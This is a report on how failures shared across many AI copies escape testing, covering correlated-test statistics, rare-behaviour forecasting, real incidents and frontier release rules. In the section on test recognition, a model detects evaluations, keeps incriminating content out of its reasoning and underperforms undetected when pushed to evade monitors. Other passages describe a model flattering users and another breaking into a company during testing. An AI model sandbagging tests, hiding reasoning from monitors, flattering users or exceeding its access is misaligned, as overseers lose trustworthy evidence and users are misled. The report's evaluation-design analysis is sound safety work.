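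*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical systems. The standard also states that ultra-high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way.

### A million tests that count as one

The variance formula for a fleet also applies to a set of tests. If every pair of m tests has correlation ρ, the average result is only as precise as it would be with a smaller number of independent tests, called the effective sample size:

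Effective sample size = m/[1 + (m−1)ρ]

A million tests with a correlation ρ of 0.0001 carry about as much information as 9,900 independent tests. If all of them pass, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of roughly one in 3,300, instead of the three in a million it would give if the tests were independent. More tests of the same kind hardly help, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ, or 10,000.

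The source of the correlation matters as well as its size. In the unknown-rate model, where ρ is also about 0.0001, testing a million copies would reveal the flaw within an hour or so. If instead every version has the flaw but it is active on only one day in 100, the mean and ρ stay the same, but a test on a single day has a 99% chance of missing the flaw, however many copies take part. Evaluators would need to test on about 300 different days to have a 95% chance of including a day when the flaw is active.

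A better design spreads the tests over many days. If evaluators run k tests each day and results from different days are independent, the effective sample size is m/[1 + (k−1)ρ], where ρ is now the correlation between tests on the same day.

| How evaluators divide a million tests | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.0001 | Effective sample size, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All on one day | about 9,900 | 1 |
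| 10,000 on each of 100 days | about 500,000 | 100 |
| 100 on each of 10,000 days | about 990,000 | 10,000 |
| One on each of a million days | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The last column describes the all-or-none model, for which testing a million copies on one day counts as a single trial. To show that it causes a disaster less than once in a million days, evaluators would need to test it for three million days, or about 8,200 years, without a disaster.

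The effective sample size describes the precision of an average, and a run with no failures at all can be even less informative. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which each test fails with probability x, and a test that follows a failure fails with probability λ. The chance of passing all n tests is:

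P(n passes) = (1−x)[1 − (1−λ)x/(1−x)]^(n−1)

Suppose a system fails one test in 1,000 on average (x = 0.001), and λ is the probability that it fails a test after failing the one before. If λ equals x, the tests are independent, and the system would pass 10,000 in a row only about once in 22,000 attempts. If λ is 0.99, its failures come in long clusters, and the probability that it passes all 10,000 is 90%. If λ is 1, that probability is 99.9%, and running more tests doesn't reduce it.

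Salako and Zhao applied this to a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, which assessors had used for a safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. They imagined an assessor who sees a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated and makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that doubt. As the system passes more tests, this assessor's confidence in it rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. Even a good system should eventually fail if its tests are independent, so a very long run of passes starts to suggest that the tests are linked or too easy, or that the evaluators are missing failures.

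A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), found that a system with no test failures can inspire less confidence than one with a few, because an isolated failure at least shows that the tests can detect a fault.

These are worst-case results, and an assessor with good evidence against correlation can avoid them. But Salako and Zhao's model leaves out correlations that depend on time, such as those caused by seasonal bad weather. AI copies that share a calendar and a news feed could easily have such correlations.

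### Forecasting the worst query

Unlike older software, a language model can give different answers to the same question, so evaluators can ask it many times and estimate how likely a bad answer is, even if most answers are fine. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this likelihood the query's elicitation probability. They use the largest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the largest in a much bigger deployment.

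Their method converts each query's probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. Results from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggest that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If ψₙ is the score that only one query in n exceeds, then for large n:

ln(1/n) = aψₙ + b

Jones and colleagues plot the ten highest scores from the test and fit a straight line to find a and b. They extend the line to a larger n, read off ψₙ, and convert it back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)). Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor, which is less than 1.

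An invented example shows how quickly the worst case can grow. Suppose evaluators have measured the first two rows of this table. The logarithm shrinks by a third from the first row to the second, so the method shrinks it by a third at each later step.

| Number of queries | Chance that the worst query produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | one in a million |
| 1,000 (measured) | one in 10,000 |
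| 10,000 (forecast) | about one in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about one in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | about one in 15 |

Nobody running the 1,000-query test once would be likely to see a bad answer, yet the trend gives warning of one.

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against sets of up to 100,000 queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the cases involving misuse. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Low forecasts are the dangerous ones because they make a model look safer than it is.

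They got similar results for harmless-looking uses. They gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions, such as acting as a health or sales assistant, and forecast how strongly the worst set would push it towards power-seeking answers in a multiple-choice test. Their forecasts of the probability of such answers were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell-curve method.

A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release rule, although it may be narrow enough to distinguish a model that is safe by a factor of 1,000 from one that is not. The forecasts also reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test data. Developers' models answer billions of queries a day, and a forecast from 100,000 queries to a billion would have to reach four orders of magnitude, with no data to check it.

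### Counting rare answers with an altered model

Estimating a very small elicitation probability directly takes a huge number of samples, and for most of their misuse forecasts Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed answer as a stand-in. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first show why repeated sampling matters. They gave five small, openly available models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. They took one answer with the randomness turned off, then 10,000 with it on.

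| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one sample | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Four of the models look almost equally safe when they answer each request once. When they answer each request 10,000 times, the worst of the four has about four times as many unsafe requests as the best.

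To avoid taking 10,000 samples for every request, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, an old technique for estimating rare events. They build an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, sample from that version, and correct for the alteration. Let P(x) be the chance that the original model gives answer x, let A(x) be the chance that the altered one does, and let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. With k samples x₁ to xₖ from the altered model, the estimate is:

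Estimated chance of harm = (1/k) × the sum of h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/A(xᵢ)

Weighting each harmful answer by the ratio P/A corrects for the alteration. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered one gives it every second time. Each harmful answer from the altered model then counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. Among 500 samples, about 250 are harmful, so their weights add up to about 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives about 0.0001, the original model's rate. With 500 samples from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

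The altered model has to resemble the original closely. If it gives harmful answers that the original would almost never give, a few samples dominate the sum and the estimate becomes erratic. Angell and colleagues therefore search for a suitable strength of alteration. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

This saving let them test how much wording matters. They had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make harmful answers more likely. Some rewrites changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the chance rose from less than one in a million to 19%. An evaluator who tests only one wording of each request could therefore badly misjudge how the model will behave when thousands of people phrase the request differently.

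The method needs access to the model's weights, so an outside evaluator would depend on the developer's cooperation. It also relies on another language model to classify answers as harmful, and that model makes mistakes. Angell and colleagues tested only single exchanges with models that answer without a long chain of reasoning, while many deployed copies now work for hours as agents.

### Changed queries and shared triggers

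Both methods assume that test queries come from the same distribution as queries after release. Jones and colleagues say that attackers may adapt to a model and that users may use it for new purposes. A small trial with real users would help, but it can't show how queries will change later. A type of question that makes up one query in a million during testing might make up one in 1,000 on the day of an earthquake or a bank failure.

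Both also treat each query as a separate draw. Angell and colleagues forecast the worst of n unseen queries by taking the probability that one query is safe and raising it to the power n, which is correct only if the queries are independent. In the invented example, one query has a one-in-15 chance of causing a failure. The expected number of failures is 0.07 if one copy receives that query, but about 6,500 if 100,000 copies read it in the same document on the same morning.

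A count of bad answers also does not measure the harm they do together. Each error may stay small if the 6,500 copies are talking to people in different countries, but if they all approve payments for one bank, the bank may run out of cash within hours.

The data these methods collect could still help measure shared failure. A query's elicitation probability is the same quantity as θ(x) in Eckhardt and Lee's model, so a developer who already had these estimates could also report the correlation between copies that receive the same query, with almost no extra work.

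### Models that recognise a test

These calculations all assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Nolan's *'I think you're testing me'* (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a technical report on the model's safety, lists awareness of evaluations as a limit on its results. In an update six days after publication, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

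OpenAI looks for this awareness in the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer, so it misses any awareness that the model doesn't write down. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what appeared in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform in evaluations without being detected. These experiments show what Astra can do when instructed. In OpenAI's ordinary alignment tests, it broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

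The rule of three gives a weaker limit on the failure rate if a model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose it recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those. Three million passes then provide only as much evidence as 300,000, and the limit rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. Even that limit is too low if the model is best at recognising the most dangerous scenarios, which may also look the most artificial.

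Testing more copies would not help, because copies with the same weights tend to pick up the same cues that they are being tested. If the model behaved differently in real use, its release would trigger that change in every copy at once, and no test that the model recognised as a test could reproduce this trigger.

Evaluators can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real work. In an OpenAI simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Such tasks should look more like ordinary use than an invented emergency does. However, a behaviour that never appeared in 54,000 independent tasks could still occur as often as once in 18,000, and results from one company's coding tasks are weak evidence of how the model would act in a hospital.

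### Tests aimed at shared failure

Evaluators could avoid the 8,200-year wait by simulating dates. Butler and Finelli were generally pessimistic about testing, but made an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If their flight system needed only one input a month, and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test would last 16 days instead of more than a million years. The date is this kind of input, since evaluators can tell a model that it is any day. Running ten copies through every day of the next ten years would take about 36,500 day-long simulations, or less simulation time if each covered only a few typical tasks. This would probably expose a leap-day fault.

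If a fault affects every copy, testing one copy per simulated day is enough to find it, so a budget of three million tests could cover three million different days. Testing two copies per day would also show whether a failure was shared or a random slip. Evaluators can vary events in the same way, by simulating a market crash, a power cut or the withdrawal of a popular tool. These tests can find a fault only if the simulation contains its trigger. Neither Jones and colleagues nor Angell and colleagues varied dates or outside events.

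Developers have already tested models against repeated attacks. In one of OpenAI's tests, an automated attacker gets n attempts and can adjust its approach after each reply. The model passes only if it resists all n. This reflects the risk in a large deployment more closely than an average over single attempts. For malicious instructions hidden in documents or web pages, OpenAI reports the average share of attacks resisted, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

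An average of 99.79% could mean that every attack works 0.21% of the time, or that about one attack in 480 works every time. Suppose a million copies read the same malicious page. In the first case, about 2,100 of them fail, whichever attack the page contains. In the second, usually none fail, but if the page contains an attack that works, they all do. Evaluators could tell these cases apart by replaying each successful attack in many fresh conversations, with different users, tools and instructions, and reporting how often it works again.

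A fleet-level stress test would run thousands of copies together with the tools and services they share in normal use. Evaluators could introduce a common shock, such as a faulty update, and record the largest number of copies that fail at once. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* did something similar on a small scale when it placed language-model agents in simulated financial markets. The test should also include the people who are meant to step in, because they can be overwhelmed, as the staff who help Waymo's cars were during the San Francisco power cut. For example, OpenAI's monitoring of its internal use of Astra alerts staff who can stop a task, and a stress test could show whether they would cope with 10,000 alerts in a minute.

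Littlewood and Strigini thought stress testing software was more useful for finding faults than for measuring reliability, because nobody knows how a given level of stress relates to conditions in use. If evaluators know how often a trigger occurs, they can partly measure reliability. Suppose a cloud company has five outages a year, and a fleet comes through 3,000 varied and independent simulations of them without a mass failure. By the rule of three, at most about one outage in 1,000 would cause a mass failure, which works out to one mass failure every 200 years. That might satisfy an insurer that plans for one-in-200-year losses. The Dutch limit for accidents that kill 100 or more people is one in ten million years, and showing that the fleet meets it would take 150 million simulated outages without a mass failure.

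## How quickly were past shared failures found and stopped?

When tests before release miss a shared fault, the harm depends on how soon someone notices it and how long the copies take to recover. Three cases show how long this has taken: CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024, OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, and Waymo's trouble during the San Francisco blackout in December 2025. The CrowdStrike update was ordinary software, not AI, but it reached millions of copies of one program at almost the same time.

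### CrowdStrike's faulty file

CrowdStrike's Falcon program monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. The company releases new versions first to its own machines, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it also sends small data files that define what the program looks for. It did not release these in stages, because it wanted to respond quickly to new threats. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the fault was in one of these files, so neither the staged releases nor the customers' choice of version offered any protection.

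CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. In February 2024, the company added a feature whose definition listed 21 inputs, although the program supplied only 20. This did no harm at first because every data file accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program didn't need to read it. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a file that required a particular value for that input. The program tried to read an input that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

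CrowdStrike had several chances to find the error. It ran 12 automated tests on the new feature, but all of them accepted any value for the 21st input. The software that checked the July file relied on the same faulty definition, so it approved the file. CrowdStrike was also reassured by a stress test in March and four earlier files that had worked. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, four successes in four attempts still leave a one-in-six chance that the next attempt fails. These four were even weaker evidence because none used the 21st input. Ariane 4's safe flights were similarly misleading because they didn't test the conditions that later caused the failure.

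CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024) reports that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices and disrupted airlines, banks, media and healthcare. Macs and Linux machines were not affected, nor were Windows computers that were offline during those 78 minutes.

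Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's software loads early when Windows starts, so many machines crashed again at every restart, and technicians had to fix them one at a time. CrowdStrike reports that about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were back online by the evening of 29 July, nearly 11 days after the release.

A shortage of technicians can make each crash more harmful when many computers crash at once. Suppose a company has 50 technicians, and each repair takes one technician 15 minutes. If the computers crash on different days, each is out of use for 15 minutes. If 10,000 crash at once, the repairs take 50 hours and the average computer is out of use for about 25 hours, 100 times as long. Neither of CrowdStrike's reports estimates the financial losses, so they don't show how much of the actual damage came from delays like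 these.

### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI took days to recognise the problem with its faulty update, which did not crash anything. It began sending a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

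The problem seems to have come from combining several changes that had each looked useful when OpenAI tested them separately. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to give more of the answers that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

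OpenAI tested the combined version before release. The new version generally did well on automated tests of ability and behaviour. Safety tests mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

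The A/B test was in effect the first stage of a staged release, and it made the fault look like an improvement. People often enjoy flattery, so a harmful change could raise the ratings OpenAI used to judge the test. A larger test using the same ratings would probably have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night, it reduced much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT adds to every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first remedy came a little over three days after the rollout began, and the full repair was finished after about five. Because OpenAI runs the model on its own servers, users did not have to fix anything.

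OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, though not all of them would have used the faulty version. OpenAI did not say how many people that version harmed. The total harm probably grew roughly in proportion to the number of conversations, because bad advice to one user did not make it harder for another to get help. This could be wrong if many people in distress needed the same crisis services that weekend, but OpenAI's accounts don't mention this.

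OpenAI said it would treat problems such as hallucination, deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests look good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give expert testers more influence and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Giving the testers more influence might have stopped this update, since they raised doubts before the release. A regulator would find it hard to require this, though, because a developer could always say that a tester's vague impression was not serious enough to justify a delay.

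### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and some of the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

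Waymo (2026) reported to California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, about two per car. It reported that the car eventually drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and that people had to retrieve it after the others. Waymo's figure counts stops, whereas SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

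On average, the cars handled crossings fairly well. Some of the long stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, but even if all of them had happened at dark signals, the cars would have made at least three-quarters of their crossings without one. The problem was that so many cars needed help in the same few hours.

A simple model of a queue shows how suddenly waiting times can rise. Suppose requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, and a help desk, treated as a single worker, can answer an average of μ an hour. The average time from request to answer is then:

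Time to answer = 1/(μ − λ)

If the desk can answer 100 requests an hour, a request takes an average of 1.2 minutes when 50 arrive each hour, six minutes when 90 arrive and an hour when 99 arrive. Once requests reach 100 an hour, the queue keeps growing until demand falls. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the street could depend on moving particular cars first. Smith suggests that a system that treats each car as independent may handle this badly.

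Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours of the outage. Requests for help rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55. But *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) says that emergency dispatchers began calling Waymo's hotline for first responders at roughly 3 p.m. By 8 p.m. they had made 31 calls and spent more than two and a half hours on them, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building.

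Suspending the service did not immediately clear the streets. The city received most reports of problem vehicles between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides. Waymo resumed service the next day. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars on the afternoon and evening of the blackout, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The true number was probably higher, because staff were too busy to record every incident. SFMTA cautions that it is difficult to separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout, which also increased 911 calls by about 40%.

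Harm here seems to have grown faster than the number of failures. A car that stops for two minutes on a quiet afternoon rarely delays an ambulance, but these cars were blocking roads and keeping dispatchers on the phone just as the city's emergency services had more calls to answer.

### A failure of operations or of driving software?

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. If he is right, even a thorough test of a single car would have missed the problem, because the car would have stopped, sent a request for help, received it within seconds and driven on.

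But Waymo also chose to make the cars wait in the road. Smith argues that if a car pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, it may not deserve the industry's label for cars that can drive themselves without human backup. Waymo changed both its operations and its software. It added an alert for sudden surges in requests, and it can now tell cars that an area has lost power, so that they ask for help less often. The cautious confirmation rule was probably safe only while few cars needed to follow it at once. Waymo says it adopted the rule early in its deployment, and that the rule had worked in smaller outages.

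Waymo had some warning. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, city dispatchers called the hotline five times without an effective response, and the company dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. A blackout was also foreseeable. An expert at George Mason University said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that the blackout was not an edge case, since California loses power all the time.

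Fixing one trigger did not protect Waymo's fleet against others. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of power and needed towing. Nobody was hurt. The mayor then asked the state to set tougher standards for robotaxis during major events and emergencies.

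A repair can also fail to fix the problem. In spring 2026, Waymo's cars mishandled construction zones on freeways, and one passenger described a car driving through traffic cones and away from the police. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Waymo updated the software during a six-week recall and prepared to return to Bay Area freeways at the end of July. Less than four months later, California ordered the cars off its freeways after new encounters with construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

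### Two further cases from 2026

A failure in Wuhan, China, closely resembled the San Francisco blackout. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police began receiving reports that robotaxis from Apollo Go, run by the technology company Baidu, had stopped in the middle of roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer estimated that the failure affected at least 100 cars (Reuters, 2026). *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes videos in which other vehicles had run into the back of stopped cars, although officials reported no injuries.

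Passengers struggled to get help, as the dispatchers in San Francisco had. One passenger said the car's emergency button repeatedly cut off the call and that reaching customer service took more than 20 calls, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a Chinese news report. Baidu suspended the service in Wuhan the next day, and cars were not reported to be operating again in parts of the city until 3 August, about four months later.

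The cause is less certain than in San Francisco, because the police statement mentioned only a system failure. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days afterwards, says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and followed a safety rule that made them stop where they were. It adds that a draft Chinese standard would require a car to handle a lost connection without remote help. If the commentary is right, the safety rule was reasonable for one car with a bad connection, but it blocked main roads when about 100 cars followed it at the same time.

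A fault in Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, has a clearer cause but did less harm. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a period of worse answers to three separate product changes. The underlying models were not at fault, and customers who used them directly through Anthropic's API noticed no difference. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation of one change, made on 26 March, which was meant to clear Claude's older reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic had fixed all three problems by 20 April.

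The complaints lasted about six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so people reported very different symptoms. When gradual releases overlap, each group of users has its own mixture of changes, and engineers may find it harder to tell which change caused a problem. The bug in the March change would also have been easy to miss in a quick test, because it appeared only after an hour's pause.

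### Which failures would a staged release have caught?

The five incidents differ widely in how long they lasted and in what a staged release could have done.

| Incident | Known exposure | Time until the first effective step | Time to recover | Would stages have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | 8.5 million computers | 78 minutes | Nearly 11 days for 99% | Yes |
| GPT-4o | Part of 500 million weekly users | About three days | About five days | Only with a test for flattery |
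| Waymo blackout | 829 cars | About 55 minutes after requests surged | Until the next day | No |
| Apollo Go | At least 100 cars | Not reported | About four months | Probably not |
| Claude Code | Not reported | Not reported | About six weeks of complaints | Perhaps, with long sessions and one change at a time |

A staged release would almost certainly have caught CrowdStrike's fault, because the file crashed computers quickly and visibly. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of the machines first and still taken 78 minutes to withdraw it, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Testing the file on one ordinary Windows computer would probably have revealed the fault too. CrowdStrike now tests each new file this way and releases it in stages. Delaying security updates can be harmful, but this file was meant to gather information about possible new attack methods, so waiting a few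 hours would probably have done little harm.

OpenAI's case shows that each stage of a release works only as well as the measurement used to decide whether to continue. Stages would have helped if OpenAI had measured flattery directly, or if it had treated the expert testers' doubts as enough reason to stop the release.

A staged rollout would not have prevented the traffic jams in San Francisco, because no new version caused them. The confirmation rule had worked while the fleet was small, and a gradual expansion would have kept producing good results until a large blackout. The same would be true of the Wuhan failure if a lost connection caused it. A fleet-level stress test would have had a better chance of exposing both problems. In a paper quoted by Smart Cities Dive, law professor Matthew Wansley argues that regulators should require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies.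 San Francisco asked the state for similar requirements that grow stricter as a company's fleet grows. A cap on the number of cars per remote worker would also have helped if it were based on demand during an emergency rather than on an ordinary day.

Only the GPT-4o incident involved a newly trained version of an AI model. The other four came from a data file, an overloaded help desk, an apparent loss of connection and changes to the software around a model. A deployment threshold that applied only when a developer released new weights would have covered one of the five.

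These incidents were chosen because they were large or well documented, so they can't show how often shared failures happen or how long they usually last. A fault that a developer catches in the first stage rarely makes the news, so the sample makes staged release look less effective than it is. The sample also omits shared failures that nobody has recognised, such as a model giving many people the same slightly wrong medical advice. Counts of incidents alone don't solve the problem. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. To turn such a count into a rate of shared failure, a regulator would need to know which incidents had the same cause, how many copies were running, and how many faults developers had caught before they spread.

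## What release rules count today, and one decision worked under each view

Most of the main laws and company policies on releasing frontier models, the most capable AI models, are based on what a model can do and how large a disaster it could help cause. None of the main laws or policies limits average harm or how closely the failures of a model's copies may be linked.

### California and New York

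California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from "a single incident", according to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) by the law firm Cooley.

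A model that killed 10,000 people a year, one at a time, would never meet the definition, which requires a "single incident". A shared failure might meet it, but it is unclear from the definition whether one fault that kills people in different towns over a week counts as one incident. Regulators who use an F-N line face the same choice between counting by event and counting by cause. The list of conduct narrows the definition further. A model that gave thousands of patients the wrong dose of a drug on the same day would not have built a weapon, committed a crime or escaped anyone's control, so the law would probably not count the deaths.

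SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. It does not forbid the release of a model that poses such a risk, and it gives no probability above which a risk becomes "material". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

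New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, after amendments brought it close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the two laws use the same definition of catastrophic risk and require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York will also set up an office to enforce the law within its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises insurers. Both states define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so whether a model is covered doesn't depend on how many copies are in use.

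### The European Union

The EU AI Act comes closer to counting copies. It defines systemic risk partly by a model's reach and by whether harm can spread at scale to the products built on it. The European Commission can consider the number of registered users, among other factors, when it decides whether a model poses such a risk. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but gives no formula for combining them.

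Developers can show that they comply by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing systemic risks. The Code calls for estimates of probability and severity, but developers may express them in words. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for the Code and SB 53 in May 2026. That framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

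Having many users makes a shared failure more dangerous, but it does not show how likely one is. The independent and all-or-none models have the same number of users, so a rule based on reach would treat them alike.

### The developers' own frameworks

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic handles SB 53's narrower definition of the term in other documents. The policy sets capability thresholds, such as the ability to replace the few experts who could develop a new biological weapon. One threshold also depends on how a model is used, covering systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets.

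Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models and explains whether their benefits justify the risks. This resembles the expected-value approach. Anthropic (2026) describes the reports as quantifying risk across its deployed models, but the policy sets no maximum level of risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Earlier versions of the policy made stricter written commitments. According to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level.

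Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capabilities. If a model reaches none of the listed levels, Google DeepMind treats its risk as acceptable. If a model reaches a level for misuse, the company considers how well the safeguards work, the "scope of the deployment", and how frequent and severe related events have been. It also wants safeguards proportionate to the expected impact of the risk. These factors roughly cover average harm and the number of users, but the framework gives no figures for them. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the newsletter frontierrisk welcomes several of the latest changes but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

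Google DeepMind also considers whether other public models have similar capabilities and few safeguards, in which case releasing one more may add little risk. That makes sense for instructions an attacker could get elsewhere, but not for shared failures, because a fault in a rival's model doesn't protect the new model's users.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, after one of its unreleased models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing and another, Astra, showed signs of reaching the highest level for cyber capability. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level and therefore needed stronger safeguards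 for release. OpenAI was still using capability levels in November, when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for both biology and AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

| Rule | Average harm | Largest single event | Number of users | Correlation between copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
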